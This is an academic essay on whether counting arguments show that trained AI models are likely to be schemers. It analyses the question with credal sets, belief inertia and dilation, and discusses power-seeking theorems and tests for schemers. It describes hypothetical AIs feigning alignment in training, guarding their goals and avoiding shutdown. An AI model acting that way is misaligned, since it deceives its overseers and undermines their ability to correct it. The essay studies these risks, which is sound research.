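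Some arguments for safety also rely on a limit to how far training can favour some models over others. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) assumes that few randomly initialised predictors would produce outputs that keep a complex, harmful plan viable. Training could still make such predictors common, so the argument also needs a bound, $C_{\text{bad}}$, on how far training can concentrate probability on them. If this bound is small, so is the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor. The strict counting argument uses the same inference, except that the dangerous group is the majority. Counting can't establish the limit on training that both arguments need.

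### Random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses different assumptions, and they yield numbers. The paper tests Nick Bostrom's thesis that agents with a wide range of ends will pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. Her desires give each possible world, meaning a complete way that things could turn out, a number that measures how well it satisfies them. Gallow puts three main conditions on the probabilities of these numbers:

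- The expected number is the same for every world.
- The probabilities are symmetric around that common mean.
- The numbers for different worlds are independent.

Many measures meet these conditions, so a theorem that follows from them is a robust claim about a whole family of measures.

Gallow's first probabilistic result is that, for any two acts A and B with different expected consequences, Sia is as likely to prefer A to B as to prefer B to A. The probability is one half under every measure in the family.

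The result is less exact for choices among more acts. Gallow assumes that each act leads to worlds that no other act leads to, because a fully described world includes what Sia did. If there are n acts, Sia then chooses each with probability at least $1/2^{n-1}$. To be chosen, an act has to beat n − 1 rivals. It beats each with probability one half, and beating some of them never makes it less likely to beat the next.

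An upper bound also follows, though Gallow doesn't state it. An act that beats all its rivals must beat any given one of them, which has probability 1/2. So every act's probability lies between $1/2^{n-1}$ and 1/2. Neither bound can be improved. Suppose Sia's desires vary little over the worlds that one act leads to, but widely over the worlds that the other acts lead to. The first act wins only if all the others come out below the mean, which has probability $1/2^{n-1}$. If instead Sia's desires vary widely only over the first act's worlds, that act wins whenever it comes out above the mean, which is half the time.

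If scheming is one act among several, no measure in this family makes it more likely than not. With ten acts, its probability ranges from about 0.002 to 0.5.

Gallow also finds that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, meaning those that concentrate probability on fewer worlds. In an illustration with three acts, she is about 38%, 33% and 29% likely to choose them. The proof requires all the numbers to have the same normal distribution, and the result can fail in the wider family. Suppose one of three acts is certain to lead to a world that Sia will almost surely find average, while the other two lead to uncertain outcomes that she might love or hate. She then chooses the certain act with a probability of about 0.25 and each of the others with a probability of about 0.375. So this bias holds under every measure only if the set is much smaller.

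### Counting plans

Scheming takes many steps, and a model can do it in many ways. Gallow extends the results from single acts to sequences of choices by treating Sia as a resolute chooser, who picks a complete plan at the start and keeps to it. Suppose there are ten prizes, one offered each day, and Sia can either take the day's prize and end the game or wait. Only one of her ten plans is to take the first prize; the other nine involve waiting on the first day. If desires are normally distributed, she is equally likely to choose each plan, so she waits with probability 0.9. A sophisticated chooser, who predicts what she will later want to do, also tends to wait, because she takes the first prize only if she prefers it to all the others.

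Playing along in training resembles waiting in this game, since it keeps later choices open. But Gallow warns that a bias towards having more choices is not the same as a bias towards survival. If surviving a round of Russian roulette gives Sia another choice and the safe option ends the game, more of Sia's plans begin with Russian roulette than with the safe option.

Readers objected to Gallow's interpretation of these results in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft posted for feedback. One commenter gave an example where most agents with random goals would improve their technology or gather resources early, because this gives them more control later. Gallow replied that there may be more plans that seek power, which favours them, but that these plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger in the example. The commenter then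 fixed the number of moves at every step, so that neither bias would apply, and answered that comparing two particular plans is beside the point. Any plan that begins by improving technology might be exactly as likely to be preferred as any plan that doesn't, even though almost all the best plans begin by improving technology.

The bounds for single plans extend to groups of plans, which gives part of an answer. (This extension is not Gallow's.) If m of the n plans involve scheming, and each plan leads to its own worlds, the probability that Sia's best plan is one of them lies between

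$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-m}} \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - \frac{1}{2^{\,m}}.$$

The lower bound comes from applying Gallow's bound to any one scheming plan and the n − m plans without scheming. The upper bound comes from the same argument with the two groups swapped. If one of ten plans involves scheming, the interval is 0.002 to 0.5. If nine do, it is 0.5 to 0.998. So the commenter is right that the best plan can be very likely to be of one kind, even if every pair of plans is evenly matched. But the lower bound depends only on the number of plans without scheming. With ten such plans, it is about 0.001, whether there are ten scheming plans or a million.

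The same bounds apply to goal-guarding, or keeping one's desires. In Gallow's example, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to get the first prize. Keeping them lets her choose the better of two worlds, while changing them leads to only one, so the probability that she keeps them is between 0.5 and 0.75 across the family. It is 2/3 if all the worlds have the same distribution.

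Several commenters rejected the assumption of independence, because someone who values one world highly will probably value similar worlds highly too. Without independence, the lower bound of $1/2^{n-1}$ can fail. For example, if the value of one plan is always the average of the values of two others, that plan is never the best. Any two plans are still equally likely to be the better of the pair, as long as the joint distribution is symmetric about the mean.

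The commenter's technology example also depends on dropping the assumption that the values of plans are independent. If every step offers the same number of moves, each first move leads to the same number of plans. If the values of all plans were also independent with the same distribution, every first move would be equally likely to lead to the best plan. Better technology has an advantage if it lets Sia reach worlds that differ more from each other and if worlds that differ more also tend to differ more in value.

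Gallow asked one critic what distribution would be better. Another commenter answered that the only non-arbitrary measure over goals is the one that actual training induces. Nobody knows that measure for scheming, but a credal set can contain both Gallow's measures and measures with correlated values. Its lower bound may then fall to 0.

### What power-seeking theorems leave out

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a weaker kind of claim in 2021. Their theorem takes any assignment of rewards to the states of an environment and considers every way of swapping those rewards between states. If one move leads to a larger set of options than another, in a precisely defined sense, it is optimal under at least as many of the swapped assignments as the other move. For example, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most of them, because shutdown is a single state with nothing after it, though a particular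 assignment can still make shutdown optimal. Under every measure in Tarsney's set, avoiding shutdown is at least as likely to be optimal as shutting down, because each measure gives the swapped versions equal weight, which is an extra assumption.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that counting these swaps reveals little about how a given agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but he could not easily have ended up with them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of value assignments that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. A measure that reflects his upbringing gives the swapped values very little weight, and including more of them adds little to the total.

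His Dreamland example shows that the theorem's result depends on the description of the environment. The example replaces the shutdown state with a large network of connected states in which the agent only counts sheep. Since Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, the theorem favours entering it and never coming back. A defender who replies that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally gives up the equal treatment of swaps that produced the result about shutdown. Dividing schemer goals by deadline similarly raised their probability.

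Thorstad also distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In the formula for scheming, the usefulness of power implies only that v(g) is above 0 for many goals. Scheming requires q × v(g) to exceed c, and c may be very large for an agent with other values.

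*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of his critique, adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AIs, so they describe what might happen if nobody used any judgement in designing them. Like Belrose and Pope's objection, this removes one argument for a high probability but gives no argument for a low one. Thorstad offers some evidence about trained models, including an exchange in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, refused to infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research. A schemer would give the same answer, so the refusal is weak evidence about scheming.

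### The hazy argument as a lower bound

Carlsmith's hazy counting argument asks only for substantive weight on scheming, absent a strong story against it. One way to reconstruct this is as a claim about a lower probability, that every admissible measure gives a schemer at least some threshold such as 0.1. (Both the reconstruction and the threshold are illustrative.)

We can test this claim on the earlier case with 297 schemer goals and three others. If the training saint stands in for an AI that shares human values, we can also use the case to test the comment that AIs end up caring about something else under "all measures that seem reasonable".

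| Set | Lower probability of a schemer | Lower probability of anything but a training saint |
|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio class, k = 10 | 0.908 | 0.968 |
| Density-ratio class, k = 99 | 0.5 | 0.751 |
| Density-ratio class, k = 10,000 | 0.0098 | 0.029 |
| Contamination class, ε = 0.1 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Mixtures of goals and classes | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Vacuous set | 0 | 0 |

The last column is never below the one before it, because no schemer is a training saint. The commenter's claim is therefore easier to defend than any claim about scheming. In the density-ratio class, misalignment is more likely than not under every measure if k is below 299, while the same holds for scheming only if k is below 99. The stand-in for misalignment is also generous to the developers, since it counts training saints as aligned even though they want whatever the developers reward, which may not be what humans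 value. Calling only some measures reasonable amounts to limiting k without stating the limit.

The hazy argument requires less than either claim. It passes the 0.1 threshold in four of the six sets, and in the density-ratio class it passes for any k up to 891.

This reading also explains why the hazy argument doesn't apply to Carlsmith's model that seeks reward so that the laboratory staff get raises. If this is added as a fourth non-schemer goal and a fifth class of model, counting classes gives both the schemer and the raise-seeker a probability of 0.2. Counting goals gives the schemer 0.987 and the raise-seeker 0.003. The lower probabilities are 0.2 for the schemer and 0.003 for the raise-seeker. Scheming therefore has substantive weight on both ways of counting, while raise-seeking has it only when counting classes. Even with only three schemer goals instead of 297, the lower probability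 of a schemer is still 0.2.

The hazy argument is more vulnerable in its treatment of hostile measures, which give schemers almost no weight. A single hostile measure in the set brings the lower probability close to 0. Joyce's rule would keep any hostile measure that is compatible with the evidence, even if nobody has an explanation to support it. The hazy argument needs a different rule, which leaves out a hostile measure until someone gives a good reason to believe it. A critic could likewise ask to leave out measures that make scheming very likely until someone explains why training would favour it. That would lower the upper probability without raising the lower one, so the two rules don't conflict. But both treat the lack of an explanation as evidence, and the hazy argument contains no defence of doing so.

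Carlsmith guesses that schemers' extra reasoning puts them at a disadvantage in a direct comparison between finished models. He therefore thinks that schemers would most likely arise if SGD happened on a suitable goal early in training and then got stuck there. An argument that only compares finished models doesn't rule out this route, so it doesn't justify a measure that gives schemers almost no weight. The argument would be stronger if the order in which training builds a model made no difference to the result. Carlsmith takes the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, in which SGD behaved much like random sampling of networks that fit the data, as weak evidence for this, but he guesses that the order does matter.

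## Belief inertia: when evidence leaves the interval unchanged

Someone might include every probability measure that the evidence doesn't rule out, however little probability it gives to schemers. Before they have any evidence, they have the vacuous set, which contains all probability measures, and the probability of a schemer ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose they then learn that schemer goals outnumber the others by 99 to 1. The uniform measure over goals gives a schemer probability 0.99. But the set also contains a measure with all its weight on the training saint and another with all its weight on one schemer goal, and the count rules out neither. The interval is therefore still 0 to 1, and it would be the same if the ratio were 2¹⁰⁰ to 1.

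Almost all other evidence also leaves the interval unchanged. If a statement E could be true whether or not the AI is a schemer, then there is a possible situation in which E is true and the AI is a schemer, and another in which E is true and it isn't. For every number x between 0 and 1, the vacuous set has a member that gives the first situation probability x and the second 1 − x. This member already gives E probability 1, so conditioning on E doesn't change it, and it still assigns probability x to the AI being a schemer. Only evidence that settles whether the AI is a schemer can change the interval. Philosophers use the term belief inertia for cases where an event's interval stays the same however much evidence arrives. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* traces it to the members that give a hypothesis probability 0 or 1, because conditioning can never change those values.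 Dropping them wouldn't help here, since every value in between also survives conditioning.

The vacuous set includes measures on which finding that one AI isn't a schemer makes it more likely that another is. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, gives an example with two coin tosses that works equally well for two AIs from one training recipe. Suppose a measure gives probability 0.01 to both being schemers, 0.01 to neither, and 0.49 to each of the two ways in which exactly one is. Each AI then has an even chance of being a schemer, but finding that the first isn't one raises the probability for the second to 0.98. Bradley thinks inertia is the correct response to complete ignorance, because a person who can't rule out such measures has no view about which way the evidence points.

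### A hundred models without a schemer

If a training recipe has produced a hundred models and none of them schemes, most people would think the next one is less likely to scheme. Suppose for now that developers have a perfect test for schemers, and that the recipe produces schemers at some unknown frequency.

Statisticians often describe beliefs about an unknown frequency with a Beta prior, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Bradley specifies each one by two numbers. The first, γ, is the probability that the next model is a schemer before any results are in, and the second, λ, is how strongly the prior resists evidence. After s schemers among n models, the probability that the next one is a schemer is

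$$\frac{\gamma\lambda + s}{\lambda + n}.$$

The prior therefore counts for as much as λ earlier models, a share γ of which were schemers. After a hundred models without a schemer, different priors give very different answers:

| λ | Probability before (γ) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0098 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

If the set contains every Beta prior, with any γ between 0 and 1 and any λ above 0, the probability that the next model is a schemer can be anywhere between 0 and 1, even after a million models without a schemer. For example, the prior with γ = 0.99 and λ = 100 million still gives 0.98. Each prior's probability approaches the true frequency as results accumulate, but however many results there are, the set contains priors whose probability has barely changed.

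This set is not vacuous, because it excludes the measures that learn backwards and never gives more than 1/2 to the event that exactly one of the next two models is a schemer. (At frequency θ that event has probability 2θ(1 − θ), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at θ = 1/2.) Bradley calls such a set near-ignorant because it gives the event of interest the whole range from 0 to 1 but still constrains the probabilities of other events.

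James Joyce mentions, but doesn't adopt, a repair that requires each prior to give some weight to every range of frequencies and to start with a probability inside some narrower interval, such as 0.1 to 0.9. Vallinder proves that this isn't enough. For any value in the starting interval and any record of results, some Beta prior meets both conditions and ends up at exactly that value. In the case of the hundred models, the prior with γ = 0.895 and λ = 17,800 ends up at 0.89. The upper probability stays at 0.9 while the lower one falls to 0, so the evidence has widened the interval.

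Vallinder also suggests a set of priors meant to avoid belief inertia. In the usual notation, a Beta prior has parameters α = γλ and β = (1 − γ)λ, and the set would include only priors in which neither parameter is more than m times the other. This fails because the ratio of α to β determines only γ. With m = 9, the set contains every prior with a starting probability γ from 0.1 to 0.9, with no limit on λ, so Vallinder's own theorem applies to it. The limit needs to be on λ, the sum of α and β.

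### From one coin to almost every belief

Joyce accepts inertia for a coin with unknown bias. He argues that someone who knows nothing about the bias also knows nothing about how toss results should change their opinion. Vallinder's main argument is that Joyce can't confine inertia to such cases. It relies on Joyce's evidence-matching rule and assumes that compatibility with the evidence is objective.

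The argument first extends the rule to beliefs held on no evidence. Nobody is ever in that position, so a prior set is hypothetical. But a person's current set comes from conditioning every member of some prior set on everything the person has learned. Any requirement on the current set therefore also applies to the prior set, which must contain every measure compatible with having no evidence.

Having no evidence rules out very few probability measures. Vallinder accepts the principal principle, which says that a person who knows that a claim's chance is x should give the claim credence x. There are similar rules about deferring to experts and about physical symmetries. All of these rules say what to believe given a certain chance, expert opinion or symmetry, but not how likely any of those is. A person's credence in a claim is the average of its possible chances, weighted by how likely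 the person thinks each chance is. The rules leave those weights open, so the credence can take any value, and the prior interval for every contingent claim is 0 to 1.

Vallinder then looks for ways to narrow the interval and finds that each depends on something the person doesn't have:

- Observed frequencies don't help, as the coin shows.
- Knowing that a coin is symmetrical helps only if other things, such as its size or the time of day, make no difference to the chance of heads. Physical theory says that they don't, but the prior interval for the theory is also 0 to 1.
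- Experts who reached a precise opinion by going beyond the evidence don't count as experts under the rule, and the claim that someone is an expert has an interval of 0 to 1 too.

The interval for any claim stays at 0 to 1 unless the evidence entails the claim or its negation. Vallinder calls this global belief inertia and considers it unacceptable in a theory of learning.

The strict rule would also undo some of the progress in choosing goal measures. Experiments on networks that learn to add seemed to rule out the uniform measure over functions. But under the strict rule, the set includes a measure on which every network trained so far is irrelevant to the next one, and which agrees with the uniform measure about that next network. The comparisons that survive hold because one event includes another. In Vallinder's example, four heads in a row are more likely than five. Similarly, scheming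 is still at most as probable as having a goal that reaches beyond the episode.

Vallinder considers changing the learning rule so that a person discards any measure that gave the evidence a probability below some threshold. Which measures remain can then depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and a measure gives finding A probability 0.25, finding B 0.5, and both together 0.2. The person discards the measure if A arrives first, but keeps it if B does, because the measure then gives A a probability of 0.4. The rule can also discard every measure in the set, and the threshold has no basis in the evidence.

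The choice of prior set therefore has to be largely subjective. Evidence and a few principles can exclude some measures, but a person may also exclude others, and how many depends partly on how cautious they want to be. Vallinder finds an alternative promising, which is to give each measure a weight that changes with the evidence, so that a person can learn even while the interval stays the same. Either way, the imprecise approach loses some of its advantage over a single measure, because both now go beyond the evidence, differing only in how far.

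This applies to both sides of the debate about scheming. Someone who thinks the number of schemer goals matters has left out probability measures that the evidence doesn't exclude, and so has someone who is reassured by a hundred well-behaved models.

### Doomsday and the width of the set

The closest precedent for using credal sets against an argument like the counting argument comes from cosmology. Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, describes the "inductive disjunctive fallacy", in which neutral support for many possibilities turns into strong support for the claim that one of them is true. The strict counting argument seems to fit this description. It starts from neutrality about which of 300 goals training will select and ends with a probability of 0.99 for a group of 297 of them. Norton blames probability theory, which cannot distinguish neutral from unfavourable evidence. Benétreau-Dupin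 (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, replies that sets of probability measures can, and offers the Doomsday argument as a test.

Richard Gott's version of that argument predicts how many humans will ever live. Let N be the total and let r be someone's birth rank, so that they are the r-th human to be born. If every rank is equally likely, r has probability 1/N given N. Gott also gives N a prior proportional to 1/N. Together these imply that

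$$P(N > x \mid r) = \frac{r}{x},$$

so with 95% probability the total is at most 20r. For someone whose rank is 100 billion, that is two trillion people. The forecast comes from two assumptions that were supposed to express ignorance.

In place of Gott's prior, Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, uses a set of priors proportional to $N^{-g}$, one for each g above 1. The paper says that the 95% bound diverges as g falls to 1, so that the set yields no prediction. But its own formulas give

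$$P(N > x \mid r) = \left(\frac{r}{x}\right)^{g},$$

which makes the 95% bound

$$x = r \times 20^{1/g}.$$

This is about 4.5r when g = 2 and about 15r when g = 1.1, and it approaches 20r as g falls to 1. It never exceeds 20r. Every member of the set therefore agrees that the total is at most 20r with a probability of at least 95%, which makes Gott's conclusion a robust claim. (The stated priors also have infinite total weight near N = 0. Starting them at N = 1 fixes this without changing the bound.)

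For the bound to diverge, the set needs flatter priors. In words, Benétreau-Dupin admits any prior that decreases towards 0 as N grows, and that wider set does contain some. One example is a prior that is uniform from 0 to a maximum M, with a slight tilt and a thin tail so that it always decreases. Its 95% bound is very nearly

$$x = r\left(\frac{M}{r}\right)^{0.95}.$$

That is about 708r when M is 1,000r and about 500,000r when M is 1,000,000r, and it grows without limit. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* also describes the wide set, but its example is a family of Pareto distributions, the kind that stays below 20r. The abstract of the published article, *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2022), repeats the claim that the imprecise approach "explains away these puzzles".

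Conditioning on the birth rank r also affects the two sets differently. Before conditioning, the probability that N is more than 20r runs from 0 to 1 in both sets. Learning r narrows this interval to between 0 and 0.05 in the set of power laws. In the wide set it stays at 0 to 1, because for an astronomically large M nearly all the remaining probability lies above 20r. So the wide set blocks the Doomsday argument only because it is inert about N.

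Benétreau-Dupin treats a prediction by the physicist Steven Weinberg in a similar way. Weinberg gave equal prior probability to every value of the universe's vacuum energy density that would allow life, then weighted each value by the number of galaxies it would produce. His prediction is about 20 times the observed value, whereas estimates from particle physics are too high by 120 orders of magnitude. Benétreau-Dupin replaces the uniform prior with a set of priors that favour different values. One can choose this set so that no observation supports the prediction, if support requires the lowest expected value after the observation to exceed the highest one before it. Benétreau-Dupin admits this standard is demanding and that under milder ones the observation still gives some support, though less than with the uniform prior.

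In both cases, the result depends on how wide the set is, and ignorance alone doesn't determine the width. The same is true of sets of goal measures. A set wide enough to neutralise any count of goals may also neutralise evidence from trained models, unless it is restricted further.

### Limiting the weight of the prior

The statistician Peter Walley proposed such a restriction. His imprecise Dirichlet model, as Bradley presents it, admits every starting probability γ between 0 and 1 but only values of λ up to a maximum L. After s schemers among n models, the probability that the next one is a schemer lies between

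$$\frac{s}{n+L} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+L}{n+L}.$$

With L = 2, observing no schemers among a hundred models narrows the interval from 0 to 1 down to 0 to 0.0196, so evidence can narrow the interval even for a near-ignorant set. The interval's width depends only on L and the number of models. After the same results, the upper probability is 0.5 with L = 100 and 0.99 with L = 10,000.

The evidence doesn't determine L either. Clinton Castro and Casey Hart argue that anyone who wants their beliefs free of arbitrary choices must keep every prior consistent with the evidence and the principles of rationality, which seems to rule out a maximum. Bradley answers that a further principle of rationality could require the lower probability of an outcome to reach some definite level after enough evidence in its favour. For example, a person might require the lower probability of a non-schemer to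 be at least 0.95 after a hundred non-schemers, which limits L to about 5.3. Bradley thinks people can reasonably choose different levels, depending on how much risk of error they accept. This is close to Vallinder's conclusion, but Bradley allows much less freedom because he leaves only L to choice.

The model also works with more than two categories. Before any results come in, every category or group of categories has an interval of 0 to 1, however fine the categories are. Bradley calls this representation insensitivity and reports that no single probability measure can have it. This property removes the problem of how to list AI goals, because the interval for a schemer is the same with four classes, six classes or 300 individual goals. But it also makes the counting argument irrelevant, because the number of schemer goals never affects the interval and only results from trained models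 can change it.

Those results are the tally of schemers across training runs that nobody can yet make, and any real test would miss some schemers. The misses matter more than one might expect. Suppose the test never flags a non-schemer but misses one schemer in ten, and that a hundred models all pass. If the recipe produced only schemers, that result would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. With a perfect test the probability would be 0, so even the priors closest to certainty would have to give way. With the imperfect one, they don't have to. The set with L = 2 contains priors with γ so near to 1 that the doubt they leave is far smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and these still make the next model almost certain to be a schemer. The interval is therefore 0 to 1 again. (This calculation is an extension of Walley's model and does not appear in Bradley's paper.)

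The model can learn from an imperfect test if γ also has limits. If γ has to lie between 0.01 and 0.99, the upper probability after a hundred passes is again only about 0.02. Bradley is right that excluding extreme starting probabilities is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning about a coin whose tosses one can see, but it is necessary for learning about schemers, whom a test can miss. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* objects to such limits because the evidence doesn't determine where to put them, so two people with the same evidence could end up with different beliefs. That seems a minor drawback if the alternative is to learn nothing from any test that can miss a schemer.

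### Rules for the set as a whole

These repairs all test measures one at a time. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, calls such rules pointwise, meaning that a set satisfies them exactly when every member does. Other rules are global. They apply to the set as a whole, so a set can satisfy one even if no member does so alone. Moss argues that the ban on inertia is global and need not be derived from rules about individual measures. A rational person should be open to changing their mind, whether their beliefs consist of one measure or many, and a set that no ordinary evidence could narrow violates that requirement directly.

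Bradley replies that a maximum for λ is a pointwise rule, since each prior either exceeds it or doesn't, and that such a maximum is enough to make learning possible. But Moss's account better explains why anyone would want a maximum. No single value of λ is irrational, since even a prior with λ = 10,000 eventually approaches the truth. Inertia arises only because the set has no largest λ, which is a property of the whole set.

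For goal measures, a global rule has to specify which evidence must be able to move the interval, because evidence that settles the question moves even the vacuous set. A rule about results from trained models again requires limits on λ and γ. A rule about counts of goals excludes the set of mixtures that combines counting goals with counting classes, because that set's lower probability is 0.25 however many schemer goals there are. But someone who thinks that training selects a kind of motivation before it selects a particular goal would say that 0.25 is right and that the count shouldn't move it. Requiring openness to evidence doesn't resolve this disagreement, which is about whether the count is evidence.

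Bradley's maximum also has a counterpart for counts. In the density-ratio class, the lower probability of a schemer is R/(R + k), so for any fixed k a large enough count brings it close to 1. Combining the classes for every finite k gives the set of all measures that assign each goal some weight. The lower probability for this set is 0 for every R, because k can always be larger. As with λ, combining the classes removes their response to the evidence, so the count matters only to someone who sets a maximum for k.

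A maximum for k is harder to defend than a maximum for λ. Choosing L = 2 means treating one's prior opinion as worth at most two observed models, and that choice can reasonably depend on how cautious a person is. A maximum for k is a claim about training, so a person's caution has no bearing on it.

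## Dilation: when evidence makes the interval wider

Evidence can leave a probability interval unchanged or make it wider. Suppose developers put the probability that an AI is a schemer at exactly 0.25 and then run a test. If the AI passes, the probability becomes 0.10 to 0.27, and if it fails, 0 to 0.70. A worked example below derives these numbers. Either result makes the probability less precise, and the developers can work this out before running the test. Statisticians call this effect dilation.

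To define it, take a list of possible results of an observation, exactly one of which will occur. In Wasserman and Seidenfeld's definition, the list dilates an event A if, for every result B,

$$\underline{P}(A \mid B) \le \underline{P}(A) \le \overline{P}(A) \le \overline{P}(A \mid B),$$

and at least one of the two outer inequalities is strict for each B. The old interval then lies inside the new one after every result. If both outer inequalities are strict for every B, the dilation is strict, so the lower end always falls and the upper end always rises. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, use "dilation" for the strict case only.

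Dilation requires every possible result to widen the interval. This is much stranger than one surprising result widening it, which happens often. A single precise measure can't dilate anything, because its lower and upper probabilities are always equal. The vacuous set can't dilate the event that an AI is a schemer either, because its interval for that event already runs from 0 to 1.

### Two tosses of a fair coin

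The standard example comes from Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, so each toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads. But how they make the second toss may depend on how the first landed, and we know nothing about the direction or strength of this dependence. The credal set contains every measure that gives each toss probability 1/2.

These measures differ only in β, the probability that both tosses land heads, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The probability that the second toss lands heads is 2β if the first landed heads and 1 − 2β if it landed tails.

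| β | Second toss heads, before | After the first lands heads | After the first lands tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Before the first toss, every measure gives heads on the second toss a probability of exactly 0.5. Afterwards the interval widens to [0, 1], whichever way the first coin landed, because the second toss always differs from the first when β is 0 and always matches it when β is 1/2.

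### What a set needs in order to dilate

The table includes the middle row, in which the tosses are independent, because Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that a closed, convex set of probability measures can dilate an event only if it contains one on which the event and the evidence are independent.

In strict dilation, the lowest value of p(A | B) in the set is below every member's p(A). The measure that gives this lowest value therefore has p(A | B) below its own p(A), so under that measure B counts against A. Likewise, B counts in favour of A under the measure with the highest p(A | B). A set therefore can't strictly dilate if its members all agree on whether B counts for or against A. If we mix the two measures, moving gradually from the first to the second, p(A and B) − p(A)p(B) changes continuously from negative to positive, so it is zero for some mixture.

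The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and whether a set that meets it actually dilates depends on its shape. For the contamination class, which mixes a base measure P with any measure at weight ε, there is an exact threshold. Let d = P(A and B) − P(A)P(B), and let $A^c$ and $B^c$ be the events that A and B don't happen. With two possible results, B and $B^c$, the class dilates A exactly when ε is larger than each of

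$$\frac{d}{P(A)P(B^c)},\quad \frac{d}{P(A^c)P(B)},\quad \frac{-d}{P(A)P(B)},\quad \frac{-d}{P(A^c)P(B^c)}.$$

Dilation occurs at a smaller ε when the two events are closer to independence under the base measure. For example, suppose the base measure gives a schemer a probability of 0.25 and gives non-schemers a 0.9 chance of passing some test. With ε = 0.2, the interval for a schemer before the test is 0.20 to 0.40.

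| Schemers' pass rate in the base measure | Dilates if ε is above | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.08 to 0.33 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.19 to 0.41 | 0.10 to 0.79 |

This much contamination dilates the interval when a test barely separates schemers from non-schemers, but not when it separates them well. In a continuous space of possibilities, there are always two events that are exactly independent under the base measure, so a contamination class dilates some event no matter how small ε is.

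Density-ratio classes never dilate. If the limit is k, the odds of any event run from 1/k to k times the base odds. Evidence changes the base odds but not these multiples. On a logarithmic scale, the interval therefore shifts without changing length, so it can never come to contain the old one. With k = 10 and the test that schemers pass 30% of the time, the interval for a schemer starts at 0.03 to 0.77. It moves to 0.01 to 0.53 after a pass and to 0.19 to 0.96 after a failure. The interval after a failure is slightly wider than the original as a range of probabilities, but it doesn't contain the original because its lower end is higher.

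Wasserman and Seidenfeld also state a converse for neighbourhoods of the uniform measure on the numbers from 0 to 1. These neighbourhoods must treat all points alike, so that rearranging the weights of one member gives another member. Such a neighbourhood is immune to dilation only if it is a density-ratio class. Immunity therefore depends on the neighbourhood's shape rather than its size. A density-ratio class with k = 10,000 leaves almost every probability open and never dilates, whereas a contamination class with ε = 0.001 is nearly a single measure and does dilate. So two classes that give nearly the same interval before testing can respond very differently to developers' test results.

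### Coins of known chance

Adding coins with known chances to any set that isn't fully precise removes the immunity, because some event then dilates. For example, the density-ratio class with R = 99 and k = 10 puts the probability that the AI is a schemer between 0.908 and 0.999. Suppose we add a fair coin and a second coin that lands heads with a chance of exactly 0.525, both independent of everything else. Let G be the event that the AI is a schemer and the second coin lands heads. Its probability is between 0.477 and 0.524.

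The fair coin "matches" G if it lands heads and G happens, or lands tails and G doesn't. Every measure gives a match a probability of exactly 0.5, because the coin is fair. If the coin lands heads, a match has the same probability as G, 0.477 to 0.524. If it lands tails, a match has the probability that G doesn't happen, 0.476 to 0.523. Both intervals contain 0.5, so the fair coin strictly dilates a match.

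This doesn't contradict the immunity result, because the enlarged set is no longer a density-ratio class. Its members can differ about goals by a factor of 10 but must agree about the coins. A density-ratio class over goals and coins together would have to allow as much disagreement about the fair coins as about the goals. Wasserman and Seidenfeld conclude that anyone who demands complete immunity and accepts that fair coins exist has to give up intervals altogether.

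A match between a coin and an AI's goals is a contrived event whose probability nobody needs to know. Wasserman and Seidenfeld concede that they have no measure of how often dilation affects events people care about, but they point to examples in earlier research. Weichselberger and Pöhlmann noted dilation in a scenario for an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's judgement, and suggested not gathering the information that caused it. Lavine noted it in predictions based on an exponential distribution, with standard neighbourhoods as the sets of measures. Wasserman and Seidenfeld advise statisticians not to worry about dilation yet, but not to dismiss it either. The next two examples are not from the literature, but they concern events that matter to the counting argument.

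### Learning how many schemer goals there are

Suppose researchers are about to discover what share of the goals that earn high reward are schemer goals. They know only that the share is either 0.49 or 0.01, and consider the two equally likely. One measure sets the probability of a schemer equal to the share. Another sets it at 0.25 whatever the share, as someone might by giving equal weight to each of Carlsmith's four classes of model. The credal set contains both measures and all their mixtures.

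Before the discovery, the measure that follows the share gives a schemer

$$0.5 \times 0.49 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.25.$$

Every member of the set therefore agrees on exactly 0.25. If the share turns out to be 0.49, the interval becomes 0.25 to 0.49, and if it turns out to be 0.01, the interval becomes 0.01 to 0.25. The interval widens whatever the researchers find, so this is dilation, but it isn't strict because one end stays at 0.25.

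The count is still informative here, unlike evidence that leaves an interval unchanged. After the high share, every measure gives a schemer a probability of at least 0.25, and after the low share, at most 0.25. The researchers learn which side of their old estimate the probability lies on, but they now disagree about how far away it is. In the earlier mixtures of goals and classes, the lower end stayed at 0.25 only because schemer goals made up more than a quarter of all the goals in every version of that case.

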